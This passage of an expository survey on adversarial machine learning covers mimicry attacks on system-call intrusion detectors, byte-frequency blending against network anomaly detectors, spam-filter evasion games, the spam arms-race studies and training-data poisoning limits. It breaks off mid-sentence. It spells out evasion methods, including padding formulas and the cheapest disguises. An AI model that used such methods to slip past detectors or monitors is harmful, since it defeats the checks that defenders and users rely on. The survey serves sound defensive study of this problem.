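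Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file-transfer (FTP) server that handled hundreds of large downloads. They then took a published attack on this server, which pH detected in its original form. Their search showed that no amount of filler could hide the attack, because no normal sequence led to three of the calls it used. So they changed its goal from opening an interactive command line to adding an administrator account, which required none of the three calls. After a few hours of work with the search program, they had a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight for the attack and the rest filler, that caused no mismatches.

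Wagner and Soto checked this sequence against stide, a stricter detector of the same family, using the database they had built. They did not turn the sequence into a working attack or run it on a computer protected by pH. The result shows that the detector's definition of normal was broad enough to include an attack, but it comes from one attack on one program under one operating system. Wagner and Soto acknowledge that it does not show how large the risk was in practice.

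Barreno and colleagues explain that Tan and colleagues rewrote their attacks so that the shortest run of system calls missing from normal activity was longer than the detector's window. A detector that checks six calls at a time cannot detect a run that is abnormal only when seven are checked together. The next version of pH checked nine, which Wagner and Soto thought might help but did not test.

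They advised developers to also record arguments and error codes, and to keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. A smaller database gives attackers less behaviour to imitate, but it also causes more false alarms when a program does something rare but legitimate. Later detectors also examined the call stack, the program's record of which functions are waiting for others to finish. By 2006, Kruegel and colleagues had responded with a more sophisticated mimicry attack that could evade most detectors based on system calls.

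### Matching the frequencies of bytes

A detector on the network examines packets instead of system calls. In *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, Wang and Stolfo presented PAYL, which learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets and how much that frequency varies. For each new packet, it measures how far each byte value's frequency is from its average, divides this by the usual variation and adds up the results. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. A program hidden in a web request stands out because web requests consist mainly of printable characters and machine code does not.

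In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, showed how an attacker could make a packet's byte frequencies match the normal profile by adding bytes that have no function. For example, suppose the profile has only three byte values, with normal traffic being 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and the attacker has to send ten bytes, six c and four b.

| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
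| Original content | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| With padding | 15 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| Content with c recoded as a | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Recoded content with padding | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

The attacker can add bytes but cannot leave any out. The six c's therefore have to become 20% of the packet, which requires 30 bytes. In general,

final length = original length × the largest value of (share in the content ÷ share in normal traffic).

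For c, this ratio is 60% ÷ 20% = 3. The attacker can make the packet much shorter by first replacing c, which is rare in normal traffic, with a, which is common. The largest ratio is then b's, 40% ÷ 30% = 1.33, and the final length is 13.3 bytes. Rounding up to 14 bytes gives a, b and c shares of 50%, 29% and 21%, close enough for most thresholds. Fogla and colleagues prove that, for a given recoding, the formula gives the shortest packet that matches the profile exactly.

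Unlike in the toy case, a recoded packet must also carry a small program that restores the original bytes, and usually a lookup table for that program. These parts cannot be recoded in the same way, because the computer has to be able to run the restoring program in the form in which it arrives. The attacker has to count the bytes in these parts first and then adjust the rest of the packet to compensate for them.

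Fogla and colleagues tested the idea on 15 days of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, almost 4.4 million packets, and gave the simulated attacker traffic from the last day. The attacker knew how PAYL worked but not its exact threshold, and needed 8 to 40 packets to build a usable copy of the profile. They used a real attack on Microsoft's media server software, with a 558-byte body. PAYL detected every version of the attack that the CLET toolkit produced.

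The blended versions went undetected if the attacker spread the attack over enough packets, because each packet then had more room for padding. The table gives the number of packets needed with the better of two recoding methods. The columns show the share of normal packets PAYL would flag at the chosen threshold. The rows for pairs are for a version of PAYL that counted pairs of neighbouring bytes.

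| Packet length and what PAYL counted | 10% flagged | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 bytes, single bytes | 17 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 418 bytes, pairs | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 730 bytes, single bytes | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 730 bytes, pairs | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,460 bytes, single bytes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,460 bytes, pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A stricter threshold only made the attack longer, and it would have raised too many false alarms to be usable. The department received about 311,000 packets with content a day, so a false alarm rate of 10% would mean about 31,000 false alarms a day, and even a rate of 0.01% would mean about 31.

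Counting pairs helped surprisingly little. It raised the attack packets' scores, but normal packets also varied more in their pairs, so the threshold had to rise too. Finding the best recoding for pairs is NP-complete, but Fogla and colleagues used a quick approximate method that was good enough. In a follow-up, *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee asked whether a program could generate such attacks automatically for any given detector. They proved that finding an optimal match is NP-complete in general, but existing solvers for other hard problems can find near-optimal matches, which are enough for the attacker, as they were against Lowd and Meek's spam filters.

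The experiment used one attack and one site, and covered only detectors that use simple statistics of a packet's content. Fogla and colleagues note that a detector that checks packets for executable code might still catch a blended attack. Such analysis takes more computing time, a serious drawback on a fast network.

### Longer sequences and a secret choice

The Columbia University group that had built PAYL already suspected that padding could defeat it. *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) presented the group's next detector, which looks at longer sequences of bytes. Suppose that normal traffic looks like "abacabacab". The string "aaaaabbbcc" contains the same letters in the same proportions, so a detector that counts single bytes cannot tell the two strings apart. A detector that looks at three-byte sequences can, because none of the eight in "aaaaabbbcc" occurs in the normal string.

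Estimating how often each longer sequence occurs is hopeless. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of five bytes, and a packet contains at most a thousand or so. Anagram therefore records only whether a sequence occurred during training, and the score of a packet is

number of sequences never seen before ÷ total number of sequences in the packet.

To save memory, Anagram stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Hash functions turn each sequence into a few positions, and the program sets the bits there to 1. If any of the bits for a later sequence is still 0, that sequence did not occur in training. If all are 1, it probably did, although other sequences may have set the same bits by chance. Anagram can therefore treat an unfamiliar sequence as familiar, but never the reverse.

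Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 90 hours of traffic to a departmental web server and tested it on another 72 hours, together with several real worms and other attacks. They report the lowest false positive rate at which the detector still caught every attack:

| Length of sequence | Counting frequencies | Recording only whether seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 30.4% | 0.021% |
| 5 bytes | 0.089% | 0.0063% |
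| 7 bytes | 0.31% | 0.0091% |

Three-byte sequences are too short because normal requests contained nearly all of those found in one attack on a web forum. Seven-byte sequences require more training before the detector has encountered most of the normal ones. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% meant about one false alarm an hour on this server. These rates are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues could use the attacks to find the best threshold, while a defender has to choose one before the attack comes.

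Anagram detected all the blended attacks generated with a program from Fogla's group. Wang and colleagues then adapted the attack by padding the packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of normal sequences. Anagram still caught every version because at least 15% to 20% of each packet had to hold code. With the longest packets, however, catching them all raised the false positive rate to about 0.1%, or roughly ten false alarms an hour. The adapted attack improved only the padding and didn't disguise the code itself as normal five-byte sequences. The test therefore shows that the attack had become harder, but not how much harder it would be for someone who designed the whole packet to evade Anagram.

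The program needed moderate computing resources. Its models occupied about 8 megabytes, and hashing took the most computation. Wang and colleagues expected the program to keep up with a network of 100 megabits per second but had not yet measured this. The false positive rate stopped falling much after about four days of training. A single attack in the training data could lead the program to treat that attack's sequences as normal from then on. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed training packets that resembled known attacks.

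They also proposed dividing each packet randomly, in a way only the defender knows, and testing the parts separately. An attacker who doesn't know the division has to make every possible part look normal, which leaves hardly any room for the attack code. Fogla and colleagues similarly suggested that the detector count pairs of bytes separated by a secret distance, such as the first and fourth bytes, the second and fifth, and so on. The detector could combine several models with different distances, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of models, and the results were preliminary.

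This kind of secret is better than hoping that nobody learns how the detector works, because each defender can choose a different one and replace it later. An attacker may still learn something about it by sending test packets. Barreno and colleagues add that changing an algorithm to withstand the worst attacks generally makes it less effective on average. In Anagram, each part of a packet contains fewer sequences than the whole, so chance differences between normal packets may affect each score more.

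### Virus scanners and altered programs

Virus scanners of the period relied mostly on signatures rather than learned classifiers, but their developers faced the same problem of altered inputs. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) used program obfuscation to generate test cases. Obfuscation changes how a program is written without changing what it does. Common methods include adding instructions that have no effect, replacing an instruction with an equivalent one and reordering instructions that don't depend on one another.

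They tested three widely used commercial scanners, and Jha summarized the scanners' resilience to these changes as "very poor". They also showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness to work out which signature a scanner uses for a particular piece of malware. Comparing versions that the scanner detects with ones it misses gives clues to the signature, much like Lowd and Meek's sign witnesses.

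In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues argued that the scanners failed because they matched a program's text and ignored what its instructions mean. A detector that analyses what instructions do can disregard useless ones and treat equivalent ones as the same. It cannot do this perfectly, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. A usable detector must therefore recognise only some equivalent programs and limit how long the analysis runs.

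### The altered attack has to work

A misspelled advertisement is still readable and a slightly speckled picture still shows the same thing, but changing one byte of an instruction may turn it into a different instruction or make the program crash. An intruder therefore cannot shift every byte a little in the direction that best evades detection, as an attacker can with the pixels of a picture.

Network traffic imposes similar limits. In the attack that Fogla and colleagues used, the web request had to begin with the 99 bytes that triggered the error in the server, and the server's memory overflowed only after it received about 10,000 bytes in total. The attacker could fill much of that space with ordinary packets but could not leave out the trigger. Barreno and colleagues mention the target system's address as another feature that is difficult to fake.

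Defenders can use these limits by choosing features that the attack needs. Padding can change the average frequency of bytes in a packet, but it cannot remove the code that restores the hidden program. An intruder can surround a harmful system call with any number of harmless ones, but still has to make the harmful call with arguments that do the damage. A detector that examines the arguments leaves the intruder fewer options than one that only lengthens the window of calls.

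The limits are looser than they first appear, because the intruder needs to preserve the attack's effect, not its original form. Many different programs have the same effect, and Wagner and Soto's intruder even accepted a different kind of damage. A test that only inserts filler into a known attack can therefore underestimate the risk, as Wagner and Soto would have done if they had stopped after their first search.

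Researchers can also overestimate the risk if they change only the numbers that a classifier receives, such as byte frequencies, until it accepts them. There may be no working program or packet with those numbers. To show that an evasion is real, researchers have to build the altered file or packet and check in an isolated system that it still does what the original did.

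## Why attackers and filters keep changing in response to each other

Attackers and defenders both lose something when they change tactics. Padding makes a hostile packet longer, and misspelling a product's name makes an advertisement look less professional. For defenders, the main loss is that a stricter filter blocks more legitimate messages. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues included both sides' losses in one model, a game between a spammer and the developer of a naive Bayes filter. They worked out the spammer's best move against an ordinary filter, and then the developer's best reply.

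### The cheapest disguise

Each player tries to maximise an average payoff per message:

developer's payoff = utility of the filter's decision − cost of measuring the features

spammer's payoff = value of the outcome − cost of the changes

Checking an email for a word costs almost nothing, but in a field such as counter-terrorism, measuring a single feature may require staff and expensive equipment. The spammer can change spam but not other people's legitimate mail. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a blocked message delivered, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth to him.

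Let the gap be the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. Each possible change j has a cost Wⱼ and lowers the score by Gⱼ. The spammer has to

minimise Σ Wⱼδⱼ, subject to Σ Gⱼδⱼ ≥ gap,

where δⱼ is 1 if he makes the change and 0 if he doesn't. He can give each feature only one new value. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers.

In the worked example, "pills, free" scores 4.0 against a threshold of 0, so the gap is 4.0. Suppose that adding a word costs 1, misspelling "pills" costs 3, and the spammer can change nothing else. Adding "draft", "meeting" and "regards" lowers the score by 4.3 at a cost of 3, while misspelling "pills" and adding "draft" lowers it by 4.2 at a cost of 4. The spammer therefore adds the three words if delivery is worth more than 3, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

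Trying every combination is impossible with a large vocabulary, and the problem is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the weights to whole steps and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = the minimum, over the values of feature i, of [cost of that value + F(i − 1, w − its reduction)].

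Leaving a feature at its current value costs nothing and doesn't lower the score. In the example, with scores in tenths, the spammer must lower the score by 40. Without "draft", he needs all three other changes (15 + 10 + 24 = 49), at a cost of 5. Adding "draft" costs 1 and leaves 22, and the lowest-cost way to cover that is "meeting" and "regards", for 2 more. That totals 3, so he adds "draft". The program stores each intermediate answer, and with 1,000 words and a gap of 40 steps it needs at most about 40,000 of them, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of words.

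A quick check rules out many messages beforehand. The most efficient change in the example lowers the score by 1.8 per unit of cost. If delivery is worth only 2, the changes worth making can lower the score by at most 3.6, which is less than the gap.

### The developer's reply

An ordinary naive Bayes filter delivers the disguised message because the negative weights of the three good words outweigh "pills" and "free". The filter learned those weights from spam that had not yet been disguised. The developer can correct for this by estimating how often a spammer would send that message after choosing the best disguise. The correction replaces the probability of the message x′ in spam with

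P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all originals x that the spammer would turn into x′.

The sum also includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unaltered, either because the filter already delivers it or because disguising it isn't worthwhile. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same.

In the example, the spammer would turn any message with "pills", "free" and fewer than three of the good words into the version with all three. Seven different originals could therefore become that version, and it could also be an unaltered message. If each good word occurs in 1% of spam, the probabilities of these eight messages add up to a million times the probability that naive Bayes assigns to the version with all three. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the score rises from −0.3 to 13.5, and the filter blocks the message.

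The filter can't list every original when a disguise involves many words. Dalvi and colleagues prove that undoing part of an optimal disguise always gives another original with the same optimal disguise. A program can therefore remove one word at a time and add up the probabilities of the results that qualify. The total is a lower bound on the full sum, and it worked well in practice. In the example, it raises the score to 5.4, still easily enough to block the message.

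The reply also makes the filter deliver some messages that the old one blocked. If delivery is worth more than 3, a rational spammer never sends "pills, free" undisguised. The formula then gives that message zero probability of appearing among spam, so the new filter delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because legitimate messages that resemble spam get through. But the new filter also delivers such a message from a spammer who hasn't disguised it.

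### Results on real messages

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. Delivery was worth 20 to the spammer. He could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet. The table gives the errors when blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as much as missing a spam message:

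| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: legitimate mail blocked | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed | Adversary-aware filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, paid for by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

After the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed every spam message, while the adversary-aware filter missed about as many as naive Bayes had before the attack. A correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. By this measure, the average utility of naive Bayes fell from 0.93 to 0.66, while the adversary-aware filter achieved 0.94.

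At a penalty of 1,000 for blocking legitimate mail, the adversary-aware filter missed 229 spam messages disguised with synonyms and 164 disguised with added words. Synonyms probably worked better because a message full of them looks more like something a person might have written than one with twenty added words strongly associated with legitimate mail.

The damage to naive Bayes was greater on a second collection, where more than half the messages were spam and the penalty for missed spam outweighed the benefit of all the correct decisions. The table has no figures for the adversary-aware filter on undisguised spam, where the formula should do worst.

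### What the reply takes for granted

Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer and the filter's developer know each other's costs and utilities, and that the spammer also knows the filter's weights. They concede this is unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that the developer has training data the spammer hasn't tampered with, and that the spammer believes he is facing an ordinary naive Bayes filter.

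The last assumption matters a great deal, because a spammer who knows about the reply can escape it by adding one word. If he adds another good word as strong as "draft" to the finished disguise, the score falls from −0.3 to −2.1. Removing any one good word now leaves a message that naive Bayes would still deliver, so no spammer looking for the lowest-cost disguise would have produced this one. The sum then contains only the message itself, and the new filter delivers it. The extra word raises the spammer's cost from 3 to 4. A developer could respond by also counting disguises that cost somewhat more than necessary, but would have to guess how much more.

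The reply can also block legitimate mail when the spammer does exactly what the developer expects. A colleague's note containing "free" and "draft" scores −0.2 in the ordinary filter. But adding "draft" is also the easiest way to disguise an advertisement containing only "free", so the correction raises the note's score to 4.4 and the filter blocks it. When spammers have thousands of words to choose from, legitimate mail should match the easiest disguise less often, which fits the low number of legitimate messages blocked on Ling-Spam.

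### Good words that lose and regain their value

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more than a dozen rounds. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and used it to plan how to disguise the next spam, and the developer used the same model to plan a response. The model performed almost as well as the filter it imitated, so the spammer did not face an artificially weak opponent.

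When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Suppose he adds "draft" and "meeting" in the first round. Both words become common in spam, so the next model stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail. In the second round he adds other words, and "draft" and "meeting" disappear from the new spam. The following model gives them large negative weights again, so he returns to them in the third round. As the two sides kept adapting, the developer's utility alternated between two values.

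This pattern arises partly because Dalvi and colleagues trained each new model only on the latest round of mail, so it contained no information about spammers' use of "draft" two rounds earlier. The adversary-aware filter still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, especially when blocking legitimate mail carried a penalty of 1,000.

### Models that predict where the contest ends

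In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that their game always has one if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. Finding it is hard, because even with only ten words that are either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail, a number with 309 digits. Using an equilibrium strategy also means assuming that the opponent plays perfectly, which Dalvi and colleagues consider highly unrealistic.

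A different approach appears in work by Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*. They criticise the 2004 model because its spammer plans against the original filter and not against the adaptive one. In their own model, a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The attacker leads by choosing a way to transform his messages, and the developer follows with the best classifier for the transformed data. A rational attacker anticipates this response and chooses the transformation T that maximises

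W(T) = average profit from the messages that still get through the best classifier against T.

A small example shows how the two kinds of game differ. Suppose a spammer earns 10 from a delivered plain advertisement and 4 from a delivered disguised one. The developer loses 1 when spam is delivered. Blocking also loses some legitimate mail, which the developer values at 0.1 when blocking plain advertisements and 2 when blocking disguised ones. If the spammer moves first, the developer blocks plain advertisements but lets disguised ones through, because blocking those would do more harm than delivering them. The spammer therefore uses the disguise and earns 4.

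The developer no longer needs the rule against plain advertisements and can save 0.1 by dropping it. In the Stackelberg game this doesn't matter, because the spammer has already moved. If the spammer can move again, he goes back to plain advertisements, the developer restores the rule, and the cycle starts over. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, with the developer applying the rule 60% of the time and the spammer making one message in ten a plain advertisement.

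Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues tested their model on a single numerical feature that averaged 5 for good objects and 1 for bad ones. Without an attack, the best classifier misclassified 0.22% of all objects. The attacker could multiply the values of the bad objects by any number in a set range, but each unit of change reduced his profit of 1 per object by a. Moving a typical bad object from 1 to 5 would therefore reduce his profit by 4a, leaving only a fifth of it at a = 0.2.

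At equilibrium, once a reached 0.2, the attacker's gain was close to zero and the error rate began to fall sharply. At a = 0.7, the error rate was almost back to its original level. Both the attacker's gain and the error rate were higher when blocking a good object was penalized more heavily relative to passing a bad one.

These results suggest judging a feature by how hard it would be for an attacker to change, as well as by how well it separates the classes today. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also found in simulations that a feature can work well at first and poorly in the long run. Their model is more useful for choosing features than for predicting how attackers and defenders will respond to each other over time, because it leaves out the months before the developer notices a new trick and assumes that the developer keeps the same type of classifier. Both models also treat all spammers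 as a single attacker.

### Cheap sending, costly mistakes and shared filters

Spam is profitable at response rates too low for almost any other advertiser. CIO Insight's *Good and Bad News on Spam* summarises "Spamalytics", a study in which researchers in Berkeley and San Diego infiltrated a botnet, a network of infected computers. They altered some of its spam so that interested recipients reached the researchers' own servers. About one message in 12.5 million led to a response, and even that rate could give a good return on advertisements for "male enhancement" products.

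If each response earns a spammer $50, sending spam at this response rate is profitable as long as a message costs less than 0.0004 cents to send. A filter that halves the share of spam delivered also halves the income per message, but a spammer who can send more messages cheaply can send twice as many. Better filtering can therefore increase the amount of spam sent, even though a smaller share of it reaches the inbox.

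A spammer pays the cost of inventing a disguise once per campaign. Spending $1,000 on a new disguise adds 0.01 cents per message to a campaign of 10 million messages, but only 0.0001 cents per message to a campaign of a billion. The costs in the 2004 game apply to each message, so they describe lost sales better than they describe the work of finding good words.

Developers can't deal with the volume of spam simply by making filters stricter. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users have to start searching the spam folder for missing messages. Paul Graham compared false positives to bugs but considered the share of spam caught a matter of performance. Spammers benefit from this caution whenever the tricks they use also appear in ordinary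 mail.

Spammers have more reason to adapt to a filter shared by millions of people, since one successful disguise can reach all of them. Hotmail's developers found that some filtering techniques that had worked well on years of old mail lost their effect within a week of deployment. Spammers may ignore a filter with few users, even if its rules are public. Large providers also have an advantage, because reports from many users quickly reveal a new spam campaign.

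### Which tricks died out and which lasted

Hotmail's counts from 2003 and 2004 show one spam trick disappearing and another becoming more common. In 2003, 5% of the spam it received used numeric HTML codes in place of ordinary letters. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so it was easy to detect, and by 2004 the trick had disappeared. Breaking up words with HTML comments and other tags was harder to detect because there were so many ways to do it, and its share of spam rose from 7% to 15%.

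Pu and Webb studied such changes systematically in 2006. They ran SpamAssassin over a large public archive and counted, month by month, what share of the spam triggered each of its tests. They called a trick extinct if it fell to zero or nearly zero, and described it as co-existing with filters if it persisted to the end of the period. The remaining tricks, which fluctuated or combined several trends, they called complex. In 2008 Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages collected in South Africa between 2003 and 2007:

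| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Co-existence | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

Irwin and Friedman infer that extinction becomes more prominent over a longer period. Their figures hardly support this, since extinction's share rose by only three percentage points while co-existence's share rose by eighteen. Even these changes may come from differences in method. Pu and Webb had not published their exact sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, and they also used a newer version of SpamAssassin with many different tests. Their definition of extinction also includes tricks that were never common in their mail, which inflates the number that seem to have died out.

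Neither study compared the changes with the dates when filters began to detect each trick. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues did so in 2010 in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that one archive had collected since 1998. They turned off the checks that needed outside information, such as lists of known spam sources, because old versions of those lists were not always available.

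Most tricks became less common after a release that detected them, but some became more common. The table shows the average share of spam that used each one:

| What the rule detects | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid message identifier in the style of Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line entirely in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 19% | 6% |
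| Message with only an HTML version | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name typical of a temporary internet address | 1% | 7% |

A spammer who sends from thousands of infected home computers can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but has less control over the name each computer announces when it connects to a mail server. Half of the ten most persistent tricks listed by Calais Guerra and colleagues concern that announcement. This fits the prediction by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues that the features hardest to change stay useful longest, although Calais Guerra and colleagues did not measure how hard any change was for a spammer.

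The falling shares do not by themselves prove that spammers were reacting to SpamAssassin. Developers write a rule when a trick is common, often near its peak, so the trick would probably become less common afterwards even if spammers ignored filters. Each release did best on spam from the year before it appeared. This could mean that spammers abandoned the newly detected tricks, as Calais Guerra and colleagues believe, or that developers had built the rules from that year's spam.

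The history of one filter rule suggests that spammers reacted slowly to it. According to jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), the rule recognised an unusual format for the marker that separates the parts of an email, and it matched about 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. It entered the project's public code in May 2004 and an official release in September. Its effectiveness stayed about the same for the first four months and then declined gradually, but in May 2005 it still caught a good portion of spam.

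The post offers two guesses about why spammers didn't react faster. Many may have used pirated bulk-mail programs and so been unable to get updates. They may also have cared less about SpamAssassin than about the filters of a large provider such as AOL. Both explanations are compatible with the quick reactions at Hotmail.

The records from Hotmail and SpamAssassin therefore suggest that filters face many spammers who adapt at different speeds. In 2010 the newest SpamAssassin release was the best match for about 60% of spam, while older releases matched the rest better. Some senders evidently kept using old methods, either because their software was old or because the methods still worked on some targets. This is a problem for a filter that assumes every spammer uses the best current disguise. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters so that developers don't let old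 spam through again when they adapt to the latest kind.

### Adaptation and ordinary drift

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett searched an archive from 2002 for weeks in which a word appeared significantly more often than its average. Words such as "free" and "click" rose and fell all year. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in the eighteenth week, when a scam about money in a Nigerian bank account was popular, and "Christmas" surged at the end of the year. In April 2003, spammers flooded inboxes with advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". When the campaign ended, most of its vocabulary was no longer useful for recognising spam.

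Some of the words in spam changed because the products and scams changed. A filter has to learn these new words, but nobody chose them to defeat it. Fawcett separates this ordinary drift from the arms race, in which spammers moved from plain subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" to broken-up words such as "v.ia.g.ra" as filters improved.

The amount of spam varies too, and this alone can change which filter is best. In one user's mail over a month, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Suppose filter A misses 20% of spam and blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 5% and blocks 1%, and blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing spam. Per 1,000 messages, the costs are:

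| Share of spam | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 71 | 84 |
| 90% | 181 | 55 |

Filter A works better when there is little spam and filter B when there is a lot, even if spammers haven't changed their messages. A developer who saw only that filter A was making more errors might wrongly conclude that spammers had found a way around it.

Dalvi and colleagues tried to simulate ordinary drift by training their filters on Ling-Spam and testing them on a second email collection. Both the ordinary and the adversary-aware filter did only slightly worse than when trained on the second collection itself. But adding a few well-chosen words to spam made naive Bayes miss every spam message. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in many ways unrelated to time, but it suggests that a filter can handle unplanned change well and still be easy to fool deliberately.

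The best evidence that senders adapted to a filter would be a trick that declined soon after one provider began to detect it but remained common in mail to providers that didn't. Field data rarely allow such a clean comparison. An archive collected in one place can't show differences between providers or what the senders knew about the filter.

Terry Sullivan's earlier analysis of 2,500 spam messages, summarised by Calais Guerra and colleagues, found much less change than an arms race would suggest. A dimension that stayed constant over time accounted for about 70% of the variation in the messages' SpamAssassin results, while one that changed over time accounted for only 16%. Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. But his sample was small, and the few messages that get past filters can change a lot even when the average message changes little.

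Longer records have since become available. *Is Email Business Dying?*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, analysed fifteen years of the same spam archive that Calais Guerra and colleagues used, after reports of falling volume raised the question in its title. Microsoft's 2026 counts of messages with invisible characters are far more detailed but cover only a few months. They don't show whether the senders stopped in May because filters caught the messages or because the loan campaign had ended.

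## Corrupting the training data, and how to protect it

To keep up with changes in spam, a filter has to learn from recent mail, and strangers write much of that mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how an attacker's message gets into the training set. If the filter retrains on everything it receives, any message the attacker sends gets in. If a person labels the training messages, the attacker's message goes in correctly labeled as spam. If the filter retrains only on its mistakes, the attacker has to write a message that the filter currently misclassifies.

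Training on a correctly labelled message can still damage a filter, as happened when a POPFile user reported the advertisement padded with the word "one". Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker writes the body of each message but not its headers, and that every attack message is labelled as spam in the training set. An attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate could do more damage, because the filter would then learn to deliver his advertisements.

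### A limit for every learning algorithm

How much corruption can a learning algorithm tolerate? Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, answer this for the worst possible attacker. Each training example has a fixed probability β of being one that the attacker chose. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the genuine examples and the internal state of the algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. An algorithm can guarantee an error below ε in each class only if

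β < ε/(1 + ε).

The corrupted share must stay below about 4.8% for an error of 5%, and below about 0.99% for an error of 1%.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the algorithm. Suppose a filter has to learn which of two newsletters, A and B, is spam. The spam newsletter makes up 5% of all spam, and the other makes up 5% of legitimate mail. If A is spam, 10,000 genuine examples of spam include 500 copies of A, and the attacker adds 500 copies of B labelled as spam. If B is spam, the attacker adds 500 copies of A instead. Either way, the algorithm receives 10,500 examples labelled as spam, including 500 copies of each newsletter. The attacker does the same to the legitimate examples, so the algorithm can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 5% of each class. The attacker supplied 500 of every 10,500 examples, or 4.8%.

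Collecting more mail doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. A better algorithm doesn't help either if the rules it can choose from include two that disagree in this way. Random mistakes are much less harmful because they don't consistently favour one wrong rule. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that many algorithms can reach any desired accuracy even if each label has a fixed chance of just under one half of being wrong.

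Kearns and Li also show that an algorithm can come close to the limit. With enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples works if the corrupted share is below ε/4, although finding that rule may take too long to be practical.

The limit is much stricter for some algorithms that learn from only one class. If the correct rule is a list of features that must all be present, and the algorithm sees only examples that satisfy it, the share of corrupted training examples it can tolerate is below ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible features. With 100 features and an error of 5%, this limit is about 0.05%.

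When a share η of the examples is corrupt, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that classifiers that decide partly at random can halve this limit. In the newsletter example, a filter that tosses a coin for every copy of A and B gets only half of them wrong on average, whichever one is spam. The limit therefore depends partly on what kind of classifier the developer accepts, though few people would want their mail sorted at random.

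All these limits describe the best that an algorithm can guarantee. A particular detector or filter may do much worse with the same amount of bad data.

### A detector that trains on whatever it accepts

An obvious precaution is to retrain only on inputs that the current classifier classifies as normal. Barreno and colleagues calculated how well this protects a simple anomaly detector. The detector's centre is the average of N training points, and it accepts every point within a distance R of that centre. It then adds the accepted points to its training data and recalculates the centre, so an intrusion far outside the boundary can't get into the training data directly.

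The attacker therefore sends points that lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest to the intrusion. The first one moves the centre by R/(N + 1), because it lies a distance R from the centre and is one of N + 1 points. The boundary moves too, so the next point can lie slightly further out, and it moves the centre by R/(N + 2). After M points, the centre has moved by D radii, where

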